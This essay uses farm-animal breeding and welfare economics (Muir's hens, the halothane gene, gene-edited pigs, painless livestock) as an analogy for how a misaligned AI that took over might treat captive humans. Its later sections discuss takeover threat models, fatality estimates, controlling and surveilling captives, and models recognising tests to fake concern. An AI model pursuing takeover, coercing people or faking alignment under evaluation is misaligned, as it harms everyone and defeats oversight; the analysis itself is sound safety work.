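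Schubert also warned that an agent rewarded for escaping injury would seek danger so that it could enjoy returning to safety. Pearce's proposal can avoid this if the agent gets pleasure from being safe rather than from escaping. For example, if an hour of safety gives 10 units of pleasure and an hour of danger gives 4, with no bonus for returning, the agent loses 6 units for each hour it spends in danger.

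Human feelings don't follow such a simple rule. Relief is itself a pleasure, and people get used to good conditions, so a fall from 10 to 4 might soon feel as bad as a fall from 0 to −6 does now. Cameron, who is happy and rarely distressed, is the closest real example of Pearce's idea. But her pain signals are faint as well as less unpleasant, so she sometimes notices a burn only when she smells it. A better test would be a person who pulled her hand from a hot stove immediately but felt fine the whole time, and researchers have not found one.

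### Captives whose keeper prevents injury

Brand's gloves failed because his patients were free to ignore the warnings, a freedom a captive may not have. The same sensors could warn the keeper, who could stop the machine, take away the tool or treat the wound. If the keeper did this reliably, the captive would need far less pain to stay healthy.

Preventing every injury would take a lot of attention, because even staying in one position too long can cause one. People shift when a hip or heel begins to hurt, and those who can't feel this or can't move develop pressure sores. The man who used to jump from heights had a sore that took a year to heal. A keeper that immobilized people who can't feel pain would have to keep turning them.

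An indifferent keeper would abolish pain only if it gained by doing so. Suppose a worker's pain prevents injuries that would lose the keeper 20 units of resources a year, but distracts her from work worth 3. Sensors could prevent the same injuries using 5 units a year. Even if removing her pain took no resources, the keeper would leave it in place, because the pain loses it 3 units a year and sensors would use 5. If sensors used only 2, the keeper would switch. It would treat pain that prevents no injury, such as most chronic pain, only if the lost work were worth more than the resources treatment used.

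A captive that felt no pain could still suffer in other ways. *Pathophysiology of Nociception and Rare Genetic Disorders with Increased Pain Threshold* describes a form of pain insensitivity, caused by mutations in the SCN11A gene, in which people feel less pain but itch severely. Fear, boredom and loneliness depend on brain systems that probably keep working when the pain nerves don't. Preventing injury would not have relieved the boredom of the uninjured mink in plain cages, or given the babies in Bucharest's institutions company, which was the main thing they lacked.

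Cameron's case suggests that a single change in body chemistry might reduce pain, fear and low mood together. But we can infer little from her cheerfulness about how she would feel in captivity. When Habib and colleagues described her, she was fit, active and living with her husband, so she had little cause to be bored or lonely.

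## Breeding and gene editing farm animals to suffer less

A keeper can sometimes reduce suffering by changing the animals instead of their conditions. Farmers have long changed animals by choosing which ones breed, and geneticists can now edit their DNA. Disenhancement means breeding or editing an animal to lack a capacity, such as pain or sight, so that it suffers less. If we could expect indifferent keepers to do this, the persistence premise would fail. So far, breeders have removed some kinds of suffering very effectively, ignored others, and made some worse, such as by breeding meat chickens that grow faster than their legs can support.

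### Muir's hens

Caged hens with untrimmed beaks may peck one another to death. Breeders have often made this worse by selecting the hens that lay the most eggs for breeding. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the most productive hens in a group are also the most aggressive, so breeding from them can reduce the total number of eggs.

Suppose a gene changes a hen's own output by d eggs a year and the output of each cage mate by s. In a cage of n hens, it changes total output by

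d + (n − 1)s

If a gene for aggression adds 20 eggs to a hen's output but reduces the output of each of her eight cage mates by 5, the cage loses 20 eggs overall (20 − 40 = −20). A breeder who looks only at each hen's record sees the gain of 20 and spreads the gene.

The geneticist William Muir began an experiment in 1982 to avoid this mistake. He put the daughters of each cock in a cage together, nine to a cage, and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage performed. Because the hens were related, a gene for aggression was likely to be in several of them, and the harm they did one another lowered the cage's result. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reported these changes:

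| Measure | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival in the year (days) | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs a day per 100 living hens | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs a year per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, the hens survived about as well as unselected hens living alone, 9.1% of which died. If they had lived longer but laid at the old rate, they would have produced about 181 eggs each, so longer survival accounts for well over half of the extra eggs. Muir concluded that the selected hens might not need their beaks trimmed and that breeding them could be profitable.

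Commercial breeders had meanwhile kept selecting hens from the same stock for how well each laid when caged alone. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, describe a comparison made about 20 years after the original sample. The researchers put hens with untrimmed beaks in brightly lit cages of 12. By 58 weeks of age, 89% of the modern commercial hens had died, compared with 54% of the unselected line and 20% of Muir's line. In single cages, the commercial hens laid the most. Farms trim beaks and dim the lights, which hides how dangerous the birds have become to one another.

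*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* reports a similar result from an experiment on quail. Quail bred only for their own weight got no heavier and died more often, while those bred with their effect on others also taken into account got heavier.

Breeders can't just replace their birds with Muir's, because most commercial hens are crosses between two or more lines. When breeders crossed Muir's hens with a commercial line, the offspring were nearly as aggressive as the commercial birds. But companies have adopted some of Muir's method. WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* reports that companies now test families in groups, in several kinds of housing, and that survival responds more to this selection than egg production does.

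Muir's hens still lived in cages without nests or anywhere to dust-bathe. A keeper may also crowd the cage further if the birds are gentler. Muir and colleagues note that this might become possible and argue that an animal's ability to cope should not be used to justify extreme conditions. In the shed described earlier, n animals each yield 10 − n units and have a welfare of 3 − n, so an indifferent keeper puts in five, each with a welfare of −2. Suppose a new breed tolerates crowding better, and each animal yields 14 − n units and has a welfare of 4 − n. The new breed is happier than the old one at any given density, but total yield, n(14 − n), is now highest with seven animals, each with a welfare of −3. If the new breed's welfare were 6 − n, the seven would each be at −1, better off than the original five but still below neutral.

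### The halothane gene in pigs

The anaesthetic gas halothane makes some pigs go rigid and dangerously hot. The same pigs may die from the stress of a truck journey. They have a mutation in RYR1, the gene for a channel that releases calcium inside muscle. When a pig with two copies of the mutation is stressed, calcium floods its muscles, which contract and produce heat. Its heart races and it struggles to breathe.

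Pig breeders produced such animals unintentionally. The mutation also makes the carcass leaner, and it was common in the Pietrain, a very lean breed. According to *Genetic Variability of Loci Affecting Meat Quality and Production*, it entered commercial herds through Pietrain boars that breeders used to reduce back fat.

The gene also had costs for producers. *Diversity across major and candidate genes in European local pig breeds* lists deaths during transport and meat that turns pale, soft and watery after slaughter. As an invented example, suppose a pig is worth EUR 150 and the gene adds EUR 4 to that value by making the meat leaner, but one more pig in a hundred dies. The deaths cost EUR 1.50 per pig, so the producer still gains EUR 2.50 and has no financial reason to remove the gene. If watery meat costs another EUR 3 per pig, he loses EUR 0.50 per pig and has a reason to remove it.

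Breeders also needed a way to find the gene. Exposing pigs to halothane revealed mainly those with two copies and missed most carriers with one, a problem that a DNA test solved. *A defect in dystrophin causes a novel porcine stress syndrome* reports that the mutation was once present in half of the pigs that arrived dead or dying at American packing plants. By 2006, only about 5% of pigs that died or could not walk had it. *Is Magnesium Supplementation an Effective Nutritional Method to Reduce Stress*, a review of magnesium in pig feed, describes the gene as bred out of commercial herds, though it persists in some local breeds.

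Pigs without the mutation can still collapse from stress. Fewer than 1% of American pigs sent to slaughter die, are injured or become too exhausted to walk, but these losses exceed $50 million a year, so the industry has reason to look for other genes that contribute to them. This figure leaves out pigs that are terrified on the truck but walk off unharmed and yield good meat.

### Gene-edited livestock

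Porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome (PRRS) is a viral disease that kills piglets and makes sows miscarry. Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene-edited bacon could be on your breakfast menu as early as next year* (2024) cites an estimate that the disease costs farmers $2.7 billion a year worldwide. The virus enters a pig's cells through a protein made by the gene CD163. In a radio report by Cochrane (2026), Lindsay Case of the breeding company PIC says the company removed 414 of the roughly 2.8 billion "letters" in the pig's DNA to disable the part the virus uses. PIC has introduced the change into four of its pig lines.

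The US FDA approved the edit in April 2025. In February 2026, PIC (2026) announced that Canada had also approved the pigs, and that Colombia, Brazil, Argentina and the Dominican Republic would treat them like any other pigs. PIC had not begun selling them because it first wanted approval from more countries, to protect trade in pork. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains that a 2023 law in England created a framework for permitting edited farm animals, but the first detailed rules under it covered only plants.

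Breeding hornless cattle would spare dairy calves the pain of having their horn buds destroyed with a hot iron. Farmers usually do this because horned cattle can injure each other and their handlers. Some beef breeds are naturally hornless, and the American company Recombinetics copied the responsible gene variant into dairy cattle. In 2019 FDA scientists found that one of its bulls also carried stray bacterial DNA from the editing process, and a plan to breed the cattle in Brazil fell through. The company's researchers have also disabled a gene that pigs need for puberty. Males without it don't mature sexually, so farmers don't need to castrate them to prevent boar taint. They are also infertile, so breeders have to restore puberty with hormones or breed from carriers. Neither animal appears to be on sale.

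The table sorts these changes by whether they save the producer money.

| Change | What it spares the animal | Saving for the producer | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hens selected by group | Pecking injuries and death | Large | Breeders use versions of it |
| Pigs without the halothane gene | Fatal stress reactions | Large | Nearly complete in commercial herds |
| PRRS-resistant pigs | A severe disease | Large | Approved in several countries |
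| Hornless dairy cattle | Burning of horn buds | Small | Edited animals not on sale |
| Pigs that need no castration | Surgery | Small | Experimental |
| Animals that mind pain less | Much of their pain | Uncertain | Tested only in rodents |

The small savings from switching to edited animals depend partly on the law. A farmer who removes horns or castrates pigs without anaesthesia saves only a few minutes' labour. If the law requires him to pay for anaesthesia, he saves that cost too, so a rule made out of concern for animals can give an indifferent farmer a reason to switch.

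Researchers often give welfare as the reason for editing. The Ecologist's *Gene edited meat 'on dinner plates soon'* reports that the Roslin Institute in Scotland says it aims to improve farm animals' welfare, particularly through resistance to disease. Roslin works with Genus, which owns PIC, on pigs, and with the chicken breeder Cobb-Vantress on resistance to bird flu. Such diseases make animals suffer, but they are also expensive for farmers. The campaign group Friends of the Earth (2026) objects that editing redesigns animals to endure factory farms. This objection is a poor reason to leave a pig exposed to PRRS, but it does support worrying about how farmers will house pigs once disease no longer limits crowding.

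### Shriver's proposal to remove the unpleasantness of pain

*Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (Shriver, 2009) proposed a change aimed directly at suffering. Adam Shriver, a philosopher, would prefer that people stopped eating factory-farmed meat, but he observed that Americans were eating more meat than when the animal liberation movement began, 222 pounds per person in 2007 compared with 190 in 1975. He argued that if people won't give up meat, they should at least get it from animals that suffer less.

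The brain registers pain and makes it unpleasant through partly separate processes, and the proposal relies on this separation. The unpleasantness depends heavily on the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain. Two experiments suggested that geneticists could reduce this region's role in pain while leaving ordinary reflexes intact.

In 2002 Feng Wei and colleagues bred mice without two enzymes, AC1 and AC8, that help strengthen connections between nerve cells after an injury. The mice pulled away from heat and pressure as quickly as normal mice. But when the researchers injected a paw with formalin, an irritant that causes lasting pain, these mice licked the paw much less than normal mice did over the next few hours. A drug that restored the missing chemical signal in the anterior cingulate brought the licking back.

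Some researchers doubt that licking measures unpleasantness, since the spinal cord can control such behaviour. Another group therefore tested whether mice avoid a place where they have been in pain. Normal mice learned to avoid a chamber where they had received formalin. Mice without P311, a small protein found mainly in the anterior cingulate, did not learn to avoid it, although they still reacted normally to heat and pressure.

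That result could mean that the pain no longer bothered the mice, or that they still suffered but failed to learn or remember where it had happened. Experimenters could distinguish these possibilities by testing whether the mice still learn to avoid a place for another reason, such as a bad smell, or whether they will work for pain relief while the pain continues.

Shriver thought the cost could be low because breeders could make the edit once and then breed from the edited animals. He expected some animals to bruise more because they would be slower to learn what to avoid, and bruises lower the value of meat. But stress also lowers it, so calmer animals might be worth more. Sows and veal calves confined in small pens have few ways to injure themselves, so they have less need for pain to help them avoid injury.

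Neither experiment involved farm animals, and nobody appears to have published an attempt to produce livestock this way. The Far Out Initiative, a small project inspired by Jo Cameron's rare mutation, aims to breed animals with a similar mutation.

### Blind hens and the ethics of disenhancement

The philosopher Paul Thompson coined the term "disenhancement" and made blind hens its best-known example. In 1985 Ali and Cheng studied a line of chickens blind from birth. The hens laid more eggs than sighted ones, ate less and did not peck one another's feathers. Thompson argued that most people would still think it wrong to breed them for egg farms. If the hens really are better off, anyone who believes that only welfare matters has to explain that judgment.

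Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues (2014), in *The Blind Hens' Challenge*, doubted that they are. The 1985 study followed the birds for only eight weeks. In later studies, birds from other blind lines walked in circles, pecked at the air and bumped into each other. They also spent less time near other birds or doing what the others were doing, probably because they couldn't see them and not because they no longer wanted company. In one experiment, nearly 30% of the blind chicks died, compared with 4% of sighted chicks.

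Sandøe and colleagues also pointed out that an option can be better than current practice without being the right choice. Someone who cares only about welfare could oppose using blind hens because it would discourage farmers from looking for better housing. But if farmers will keep hens on a large scale anyway, and disenhancement improves the hens' lives more than any long-term alternative, Sandøe and colleagues see no reason to oppose it.

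No commercial breeder had taken up the idea by then, even though the first study suggested that blind hens would lay more eggs on less feed. This seems to count against the view that producers do whatever is profitable, but poor fertility and weak chicks may have made blind hens unprofitable. Producers also had reason to fear the public's reaction. Faunalytics' *What The Public Thinks About Genome Editing In Farmed Animals* summarizes discussions in which participants, unprompted, raised the idea of animals that can't feel pain, and most rejected it. Such objections would not restrain an indifferent optimizer that had no customers to please.

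Bodily harm may matter less to an animal that doesn't suffer from it. *Painless Meat and Anthropomorphic Objections* (2009), a blog post, argues that injury matters to people partly because it interferes with their larger projects, which animals such as pigs lack. On this view, a cow that isn't bothered by a bruise loses nothing. Kazez (2009), in *knock out meat continued*, raises a harder objection, expecting workers to handle such animals more roughly if they believe the animals feel less pain. If the edit only partly worked, or left fear intact, an animal might suffer more than before. Shriver accepted this risk and endorsed the philosopher Bernard Rollin's rule that an engineered animal should be no worse off than its parent stock.

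*No Pain, No Gain?* (Devolder and Eggel, 2019) defends genetically altering most of the roughly 12 million animals used in research each year in the European Union so that they suffer less. Critics object that painless animals would make people more comfortable with animal experiments and delay the end of those experiments. Devolder and Eggel compare their proposal to giving methadone to people addicted to heroin, which reduces harm while other efforts continue. They consider the objection stronger for farms, because replacing animal experiments is an eventual goal of EU law and ending factory farming is not.

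Scientists might also object that an animal's inability to suffer would distort their results. Devolder and Eggel reply that untreated pain also distorts results, since it changes how an animal eats, breathes and responds to stress. They would judge each study separately, because some, such as trials of painkillers, need animals that feel pain.

### What a more capable breeder would gain

In these cases, breeders have removed suffering when it came with dead animals, lost eggs or spoiled meat, and have mostly left it alone when it cost them nothing. This pattern is weaker evidence about pain than about pecking or disease. Pig breeders had a test for the halothane gene, but they have never had a proven way to make a pig mind pain less. We therefore can't infer that they would refuse one, and a far more capable breeder might find one quickly.

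Let F be the cost of developing the change, N the number of animals that would carry it, g what the keeper gains from each calmer animal, and k the extra cost of protecting each one from injury. The change pays if

N(g − k) > F

Suppose a trait costs $100 million to develop and a billion animals carry it, which works out to 10 cents per animal. If calmness is worth 50 cents per animal and extra protection costs 20, the keeper gains $200 million after development costs. If protection costs 60 cents, the keeper loses money however many animals it has. Greater skill lowers the development cost (F), but it helps the animals only if the value of calmness (g) is larger than the cost of extra protection (k).

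There is a fair case that g would often be larger. Stress can spoil meat, frightened cows give less milk, and animals that fight restraint are harder to handle. A breeder able to remove fear, pain and frustration together might reduce all of these problems at once. But the same feelings also support useful behaviour. Shriver cites studies in which mother animals stopped responding to their young after damage to the anterior cingulate, which would matter to a farmer who relies on sows to nurse piglets. Muir and colleagues cite research in which hens that sat and rested more, and fought less, were also less productive. A capable breeder could look for a change that keeps the useful behaviour without the distress, but an indifferent one would make the effort only if the distress itself made production less efficient.

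Such a breeder might also remove only the signs of suffering. After a disturbance, one flighty strain of hens panicked, but their heart rates returned to normal sooner than those of a docile strain, so the docile birds may have been too frightened to move. A keeper who wanted quiet hens might well have chosen the docile strain. A hen bred not to dust-bathe might still want to, and would have lost a way of getting rid of parasites. Breeding for a low hormone response to one kind of stress may not help with other kinds. Birds bred for a high or low hormone response to social conflict did not differ when the stress came from something else.

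A more capable breeder would make fewer of these mistakes where hidden fear wastes feed or weakens the animal, because it would look for the cause of the loss. But, as with sedatives in nursing homes, it would have no reason to prefer a calm strain to a frightened one that was just as quiet and productive.

Shriver himself would prefer meat grown from cells, because it would leave no doubt about whether an animal was suffering. An agent that understood hens' brains well enough to remove their distress might also be able to get what it wants without keeping hens.

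## What would happen to humans kept by a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI would have no use for people if machines that can't suffer did the same work with fewer resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argues that a capable AI truly indifferent to humans would kill them all. It could use the energy in living things, and if it enclosed the sun to collect more, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier for the AI than watching them. One reader replied that guarding each person with even several superintelligences would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

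Horses became much rarer after cars replaced them, and Soares notes that the remaining ones exist because some people enjoy having them. Similarly, people might survive a takeover if the AI still needed them, if it wanted something connected with them, or if someone else offered it something in exchange for keeping them alive.

### What an AI might keep people for

The reason for keeping people determines which parts of their lives the AI would look after.

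| Reason | What the AI would protect | What it could neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Health, skill and, in some jobs, goodwill | Leisure, family life, old age |
| Experiments | Whatever makes the results reliable | Fear and pain that don't spoil the results |
| Bargaining | Whatever the other party values and can check | Everything else |
| Preferences left over from training | The feature it wants, such as approval | The rest of the person's life |
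| Insurance | Abilities it might need one day | Comfort that doesn't affect those abilities |

An AI runs on computers that need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Until robots can do all the mining, building and repairs, it needs human workers, who need food, sleep and medical care. An engineer at a power station has to notice faults and decide what to do about them, so Fenoaltea's argument about vineyards suggests that the AI would do better to reward her than to hurt her. Clearing rubble is more like digging ditches, so threats might work well enough for that. The AI would have little reason to let its workers raise children if it expected robots to replace them within five years.

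*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee humans a wage they can live on. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, and some people hope it means humans will always have work. Suppose a person's work is worth $5 a day to an AI, but the AI could earn $20 a day by putting the land and energy that keep her alive to another use. The AI would then gain by letting her starve.

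An AI might also study people, to predict what the survivors will do or to learn how intelligent life develops, in case it meets aliens. It would need healthy subjects for many experiments and frightened or injured ones for others. It might need fewer subjects than human scientists, since it could scan one brain and run copies. But if the copies were conscious, it could run a painful experiment on the same mind millions of times. Nick Bostrom suggested that an AI would discard such simulations once it had nothing more to learn from them, which would limit how long each one suffered.

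An AI might keep people alive because someone else wants them alive. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, mentions in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that sparing people could help an AI keep human allies for a while. It could also hold people hostage, as discussed earlier. Much later, it might meet aliens who would pay for living humans, and Soares considers it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states to sell to such buyers. A stored brain state feels nothing, so storage would be neutral for the person until someone revived her, and her life after that would depend on the buyer.

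Some of these proposed deals involve parties the AI can never meet. For example, humans or aliens elsewhere might simulate AIs that falsely believe they have taken over, and reward those that treat people kindly. An AI that suspected it was in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind. *Message to Any Future AI* tries to create this suspicion in future AIs. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, takes such arguments seriously when the AI would give up very little by being kind. Soares says a related argument about cooperating with distant civilizations has seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has looked at it closely.

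A misaligned AI might also keep people as insurance. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist, expects an AI focused on a single task to exterminate humanity, and sees only one realistic way for humans to survive, as caretakers who form the AI's last line of defence. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests that a sentient superintelligence might preserve humans in case it couldn't reproduce some of their experiences. Another of his principles is that a superintelligence would give beings it considers less sentient fewer rights and resources than its own kind. He says he has no empirical evidence for these principles. An AI that kept humans as insurance would also have a reason to keep only a small, varied population, much as a seed bank stores a few seeds of each plant.

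A. Nobody's essay *Living with AGI* describes obedient human caretakers whom an AI would engineer to be happy. A comment on the essay objects that people made fully obedient and content might lose the flexible thinking the AI kept them for. If so, an indifferent AI would stop making them happier once the loss in problem-solving outweighed the gain in obedience.

### Human-like creatures that approve of everything

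Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for answers that people like. A misaligned AI might therefore want something that involves people, such as their approval, without wanting them to live well. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has an ending of this kind. After killing humanity, the AIs breed human-like creatures that differ from people about as much as corgis do from wolves. These creatures sit in something like an office all day, looking at reports of what the AIs are doing and excitedly approving of everything.

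This is a strong counterexample to the persistence premise, that the keeper can't remove distress or gains too little by removing it. A miserable creature might not approve of anything, so the AI has a reason to design misery out. It would do this without caring about the creatures, just as pig breeders removed the halothane gene to save money.

The creatures' lives could still be bad. The AI optimizes for approval, and the creatures may look excited without feeling any pleasure, just as a quiet hen may be terrified. The AI would also have no reason to prevent suffering that didn't affect approval. If the creatures approved just as eagerly with aching backs, it might do nothing about the pain.

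The design would not help anyone alive today either. One reader asked why the AIs would kill people and then build imitations instead of just taking away people's power and keeping them. The scenario's writers answered that they are very uncertain about the AIs' goals, and think it quite plausible that such AIs would keep almost everyone alive, perhaps with decent though very strange lives.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI with a leftover preference for preserving humans would treat them so well. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from the supplement to their book, considers an AI that wants to preserve humans as conservationists preserve nature. People campaign for pandas and ignore the giant earwig, and many would alter botflies so that their larvae no longer hurt the animals they eat. An AI's wish to preserve people would likewise be mixed with its other wishes, so it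 might breed humans who have no music or who never feel lonely.

Captives altered so that they couldn't feel lonely would be spared one of the worst effects of isolation, while captives left without music would lose a pleasure. An AI that chose its changes without regard to welfare might make either one, so we can't assume that altered humans would suffer. If they were happy, it would be by luck or because their happiness served the AI's goals.

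### Whether a weaker AI would cause more suffering

The March 2026 forum post comparing captive humans to farm animals argues that, among misaligned AIs able to defeat humanity, weaker ones would cause more suffering. A very powerful AI might kill everyone within days. A weaker one would fight a longer war with cruder methods, and would need people as workers, as subjects for modelling human behaviour, or as parts of systems it couldn't build from scratch. If it had a distorted preference about humans, it would need real ones to satisfy that preference, whereas a stronger AI could build substitutes. The post concludes that if alignment fails, it would be better for it to fail later, when AI is more capable.

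This claim is about what happens after an AI wins, and weaker AIs are less likely to win. Suppose a weak AI has a 20% chance of winning and would then cause 10 units of suffering, while a strong one has a 60% chance and would cause 4. The weak AI is worse if it wins, but its expected suffering is 2 units, compared with 2.4 for the strong AI. The post gives a related objection, that a weak AI's failed attempt could warn people in time to prevent later ones, but leaves open how likely people are to use such a warning well.

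A commenter on the post objected that the argument doesn't apply to an AI that wants people to suffer. The reply was that a weak AI of this kind would eventually become strong, so the weak and strong versions would end up about equally bad. An indifferent AI would also become stronger, but it would then stop needing people. If a billion people worked for it for three years before robots replaced them, their captivity would total three billion years, which is vast but limited. A stronger AI that kept a million unhappy human-like creatures for 10,000 years would cause ten billion years of captivity. The post concedes in a footnote that engineered substitutes might suffer if they were sentient.

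The history of farming supports only part of the argument. Technology made most working horses unnecessary, but it also helped farmers raise far more animals for meat. Greater capability can therefore increase suffering for a long time before substitutes reduce it. This fits the post's idea of a dangerous middle zone, in which an AI is strong enough to defeat people but too weak to do without them. We can't infer from farming how quickly an AI would pass through that zone.

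An AI that needs people can also have a reason to treat them well. If it depended on engineers, doctors and truck drivers, it would need to keep most of an economy running, and it might get more from people who still had wages, families and some freedom. It might even hide its control from them. As it built more machines, it would need less skill and initiative from people, and more of the remaining work might be simple and easy to supervise. The worst time for captives might therefore come when the AI still had a use for human bodies but no longer needed anyone's goodwill. An AI at that stage would be of intermediate strength, stronger than the weakest one able to win.

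Some writers expect humans and AI to coexist even if the AI has no affection for people. Humans could wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, perhaps because the wolves deter other predators. The wolves hunt rodents instead of the young monkeys. An AI might likewise trade with people, avoid them or ignore them if fighting them would use more resources. Greater power would make both destroying people and leaving them alone easier for the AI.

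These examples show that a powerful species can have selfish reasons to spare a weaker one, but they offer less reassurance about an agent that can invent replacements. Farmers protect bees because they have nothing as good, and Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI could turn a person's atoms into a better trading partner. An AI that ignored people would be safe only if none of its projects needed the land, air or sunlight that people depend on.

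### How much concern would be enough

Slight concern for farm animals often fails to protect them, because even 30 cents for pain relief can be too much for a pig farmer with a thin profit margin. But if an AI expects to use the resources of many galaxies, keeping everyone on Earth alive would take only a tiny fraction of those resources.

Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, working computer copies of their brains, might take about a trillionth of those resources. Christiano gives a similar range and notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting nature and on respecting gods they don't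 believe in. He therefore thinks an AI's tiny preferences for or against people would matter more than the resources it could get by killing them.

Yudkowsky agrees that a very small amount of concern would be enough, but he doesn't expect an AI to have any. In a Q&A for the Bankless podcast, he compared the problem to writing an old operating system that occasionally behaves like Windows 11, which would still require programmers to write all of Windows 11. He argued that making an AI care a little about people is likewise as hard as making it care completely.

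The comparison works if concern for people is complicated and developers have to specify it exactly. Christiano thinks that preferences form messily, and that there are many ways for an AI to care slightly about the civilization that made it. Human concern for animals is real but badly specified, and people save pandas while leaving hens in cages. An AI could easily have similarly patchy concern for people, which makes Christiano's position on survival fairly strong, but it is much less clear that such concern would give people good lives.

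An AI could want people to survive without caring whether they live well. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a tiny motive to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and put people in a shelter. Suppose the shelter takes 1 unit of resources and making it pleasant takes another. An AI that would use up to 3 units to keep people alive, but none for their welfare, would build the bare shelter. If it would also use up to 2 units to make their lives there pleasant, it would make the shelter pleasant. So when pleasant lives take this few resources, even very slight concern could give people good lives, if it was concern for how they feel.

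Greenblatt also lists ways an AI's slight concern for people could fail to protect them. An impatient AI might refuse even a month's delay. AIs competing for resources might all neglect people because any that spared them would fall behind, much as pig farmers avoid paying for anaesthesia that their competitors don't use. And an AI might never get around to such a small priority, as human organizations often don't.

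He combines these possibilities into rough odds, assuming misaligned AIs take over. He thinks it 85% likely that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive and 80% likely that such a motive would be enough, which gives about 70% for both. After allowing for some chance that the AIs care more strongly, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. Smaller risks from AIs that want to kill people and from the takeover itself raise his estimate for extinction to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so overall he expects a takeover to kill about half of the people now living.

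Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and very speculative, and other people's guesses vary widely.

| Who | Estimate, if misaligned AIs take over | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 25% extinction; half of people die on average | Slight concern is likely and survival takes few resources |
| Christiano | About 50% that billions die | Tiny preferences could decide, but AIs may fight |
| A reader replying to Greenblatt | At most 10–15% that AIs care even a little | Useful concern requires alignment to have gone well |

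The reader sees only a 1% chance that training would leave an AI with concern for humans, and thinks deals with aliens are somewhat more likely. If human-related goals did survive in an AI, he expects it to run crude simulations of people who praise it all day. In a comment under Soares's essay, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people, but later lowered it to 20%.

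None of these numbers is the probability that people kept by an AI would suffer. Greenblatt counts someone in a shelter as alive, however she feels, and counts someone as dead if an AI has rewired her brain against her will to approve of it. He adds that some fates could be worse than death, particularly if an AI used people to make threats. Widespread suffering could therefore be likely or unlikely even if the chance of extinction is low.

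### How today's AI models weigh animal welfare

If a later AI is to treat people as people treat animals, existing models' judgments about the treatment of animals are relevant. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for speciesism, or discrimination by species. They gave the models 1,003 statements, such as a remark praising a pigskin jacket. The models identified 86% of the statements as speciesist but rated only 34% of them morally wrong. They rated the use of animals for fur as wrong most often (49%) and for meat least often (28%), a pattern similar to attitudes in Western societies.

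In these results, more capable models did not appear to show more concern for animals. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.7 and 4) judged 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements wrong. Later models may behave differently.

Other tests comparing models with people gave mixed results. On a speciesism scale from 1 (least) to 7 (most), Americans averaged about 3.6 and seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. But when the models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always chose one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. They favoured humans more strongly than adults or children did.

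A third test was about who should get a life-saving medicine. When a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference. When the chimpanzee had greater abilities, five of the seven models favoured the chimpanzee. People favoured the human in both cases. A superintelligence that ranked beings by mental ability might put humans well below itself. However, the question emphasized mental ability, and Jotautaitė and colleagues caution that models might give weight to any trait a question emphasizes.

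These models don't appear indifferent. Their answers resemble the weak, selective concern of human societies, which condemn cruelty to dogs but accept it on farms. When four models were asked to continue sentences about killing or eating animals, they refused about 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins, but went along with the sentence 59% of the time for pigs, cows and chickens. They gave less protection to species that people use, which is a bad sign if an AI ever came to see humans as a resource.

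The evidence about later behaviour is weak, though. A model may recognize a test and give the answer its developers would like. The psychological tests were probably in the models' training data, and small changes in wording can change the answers. Judging a remark about leather is also very different from managing a farm, where the model would have to give something up to help an animal. People often condemn cruelty and still buy the cheapest eggs. A misaligned AI that wanted its developers to trust it would have another reason to fake concern.

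Future developers may train their systems very differently, and an AI that helped to design its successors might give them different goals. So a current model's lack of concern for hens doesn't show that a later AI would neglect humans. Today's models value people far more than other animals, and later systems might keep some of that preference.

Leighton and Veldran warn instead that an AI faithful to society's present values could make society's moral blind spots permanent. Such an AI would probably protect humans while continuing to farm animals, or might treat artificial minds as we treat farmed animals.

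### How captive humans differ from farm animals

A caged hen can be frightened and frustrated, but people would also know that they would never leave, which a hen doesn't. They would remember what they had lost, and they could grieve for distant relatives and dread what the AI might do next year. But people can also understand explanations, so if the AI kept its rules stable and told them how to avoid harm, they could avoid some of the helplessness that made Weiss's rats ill. If the AI falsely convinced people that they were sheltering from a disaster, they would probably be less distressed than if they knew they were in a prison.

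People can also plan together to escape or to sabotage machines. To prevent this, a weak AI would have some reason to give them lives good enough that they wouldn't want to risk losing them, but it might instead separate them, watch them constantly, sedate them, or punish a few to frighten the rest. Isolation would be especially harmful, because company is one of the main things that make confinement bearable.

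Farm animals can't say where it hurts, which is one reason dairy managers overlook lame cows. Human workers can report a toothache or a dangerous machine, so an AI could fix problems that reduced output before they got worse. But workers might exaggerate an illness to get some rest, or hide it if the AI killed people who couldn't work. If the AI couldn't trust what people told it, it would probably measure their bodies and brains directly. This would help it find both pain that interfered with work and the threats people feared most.

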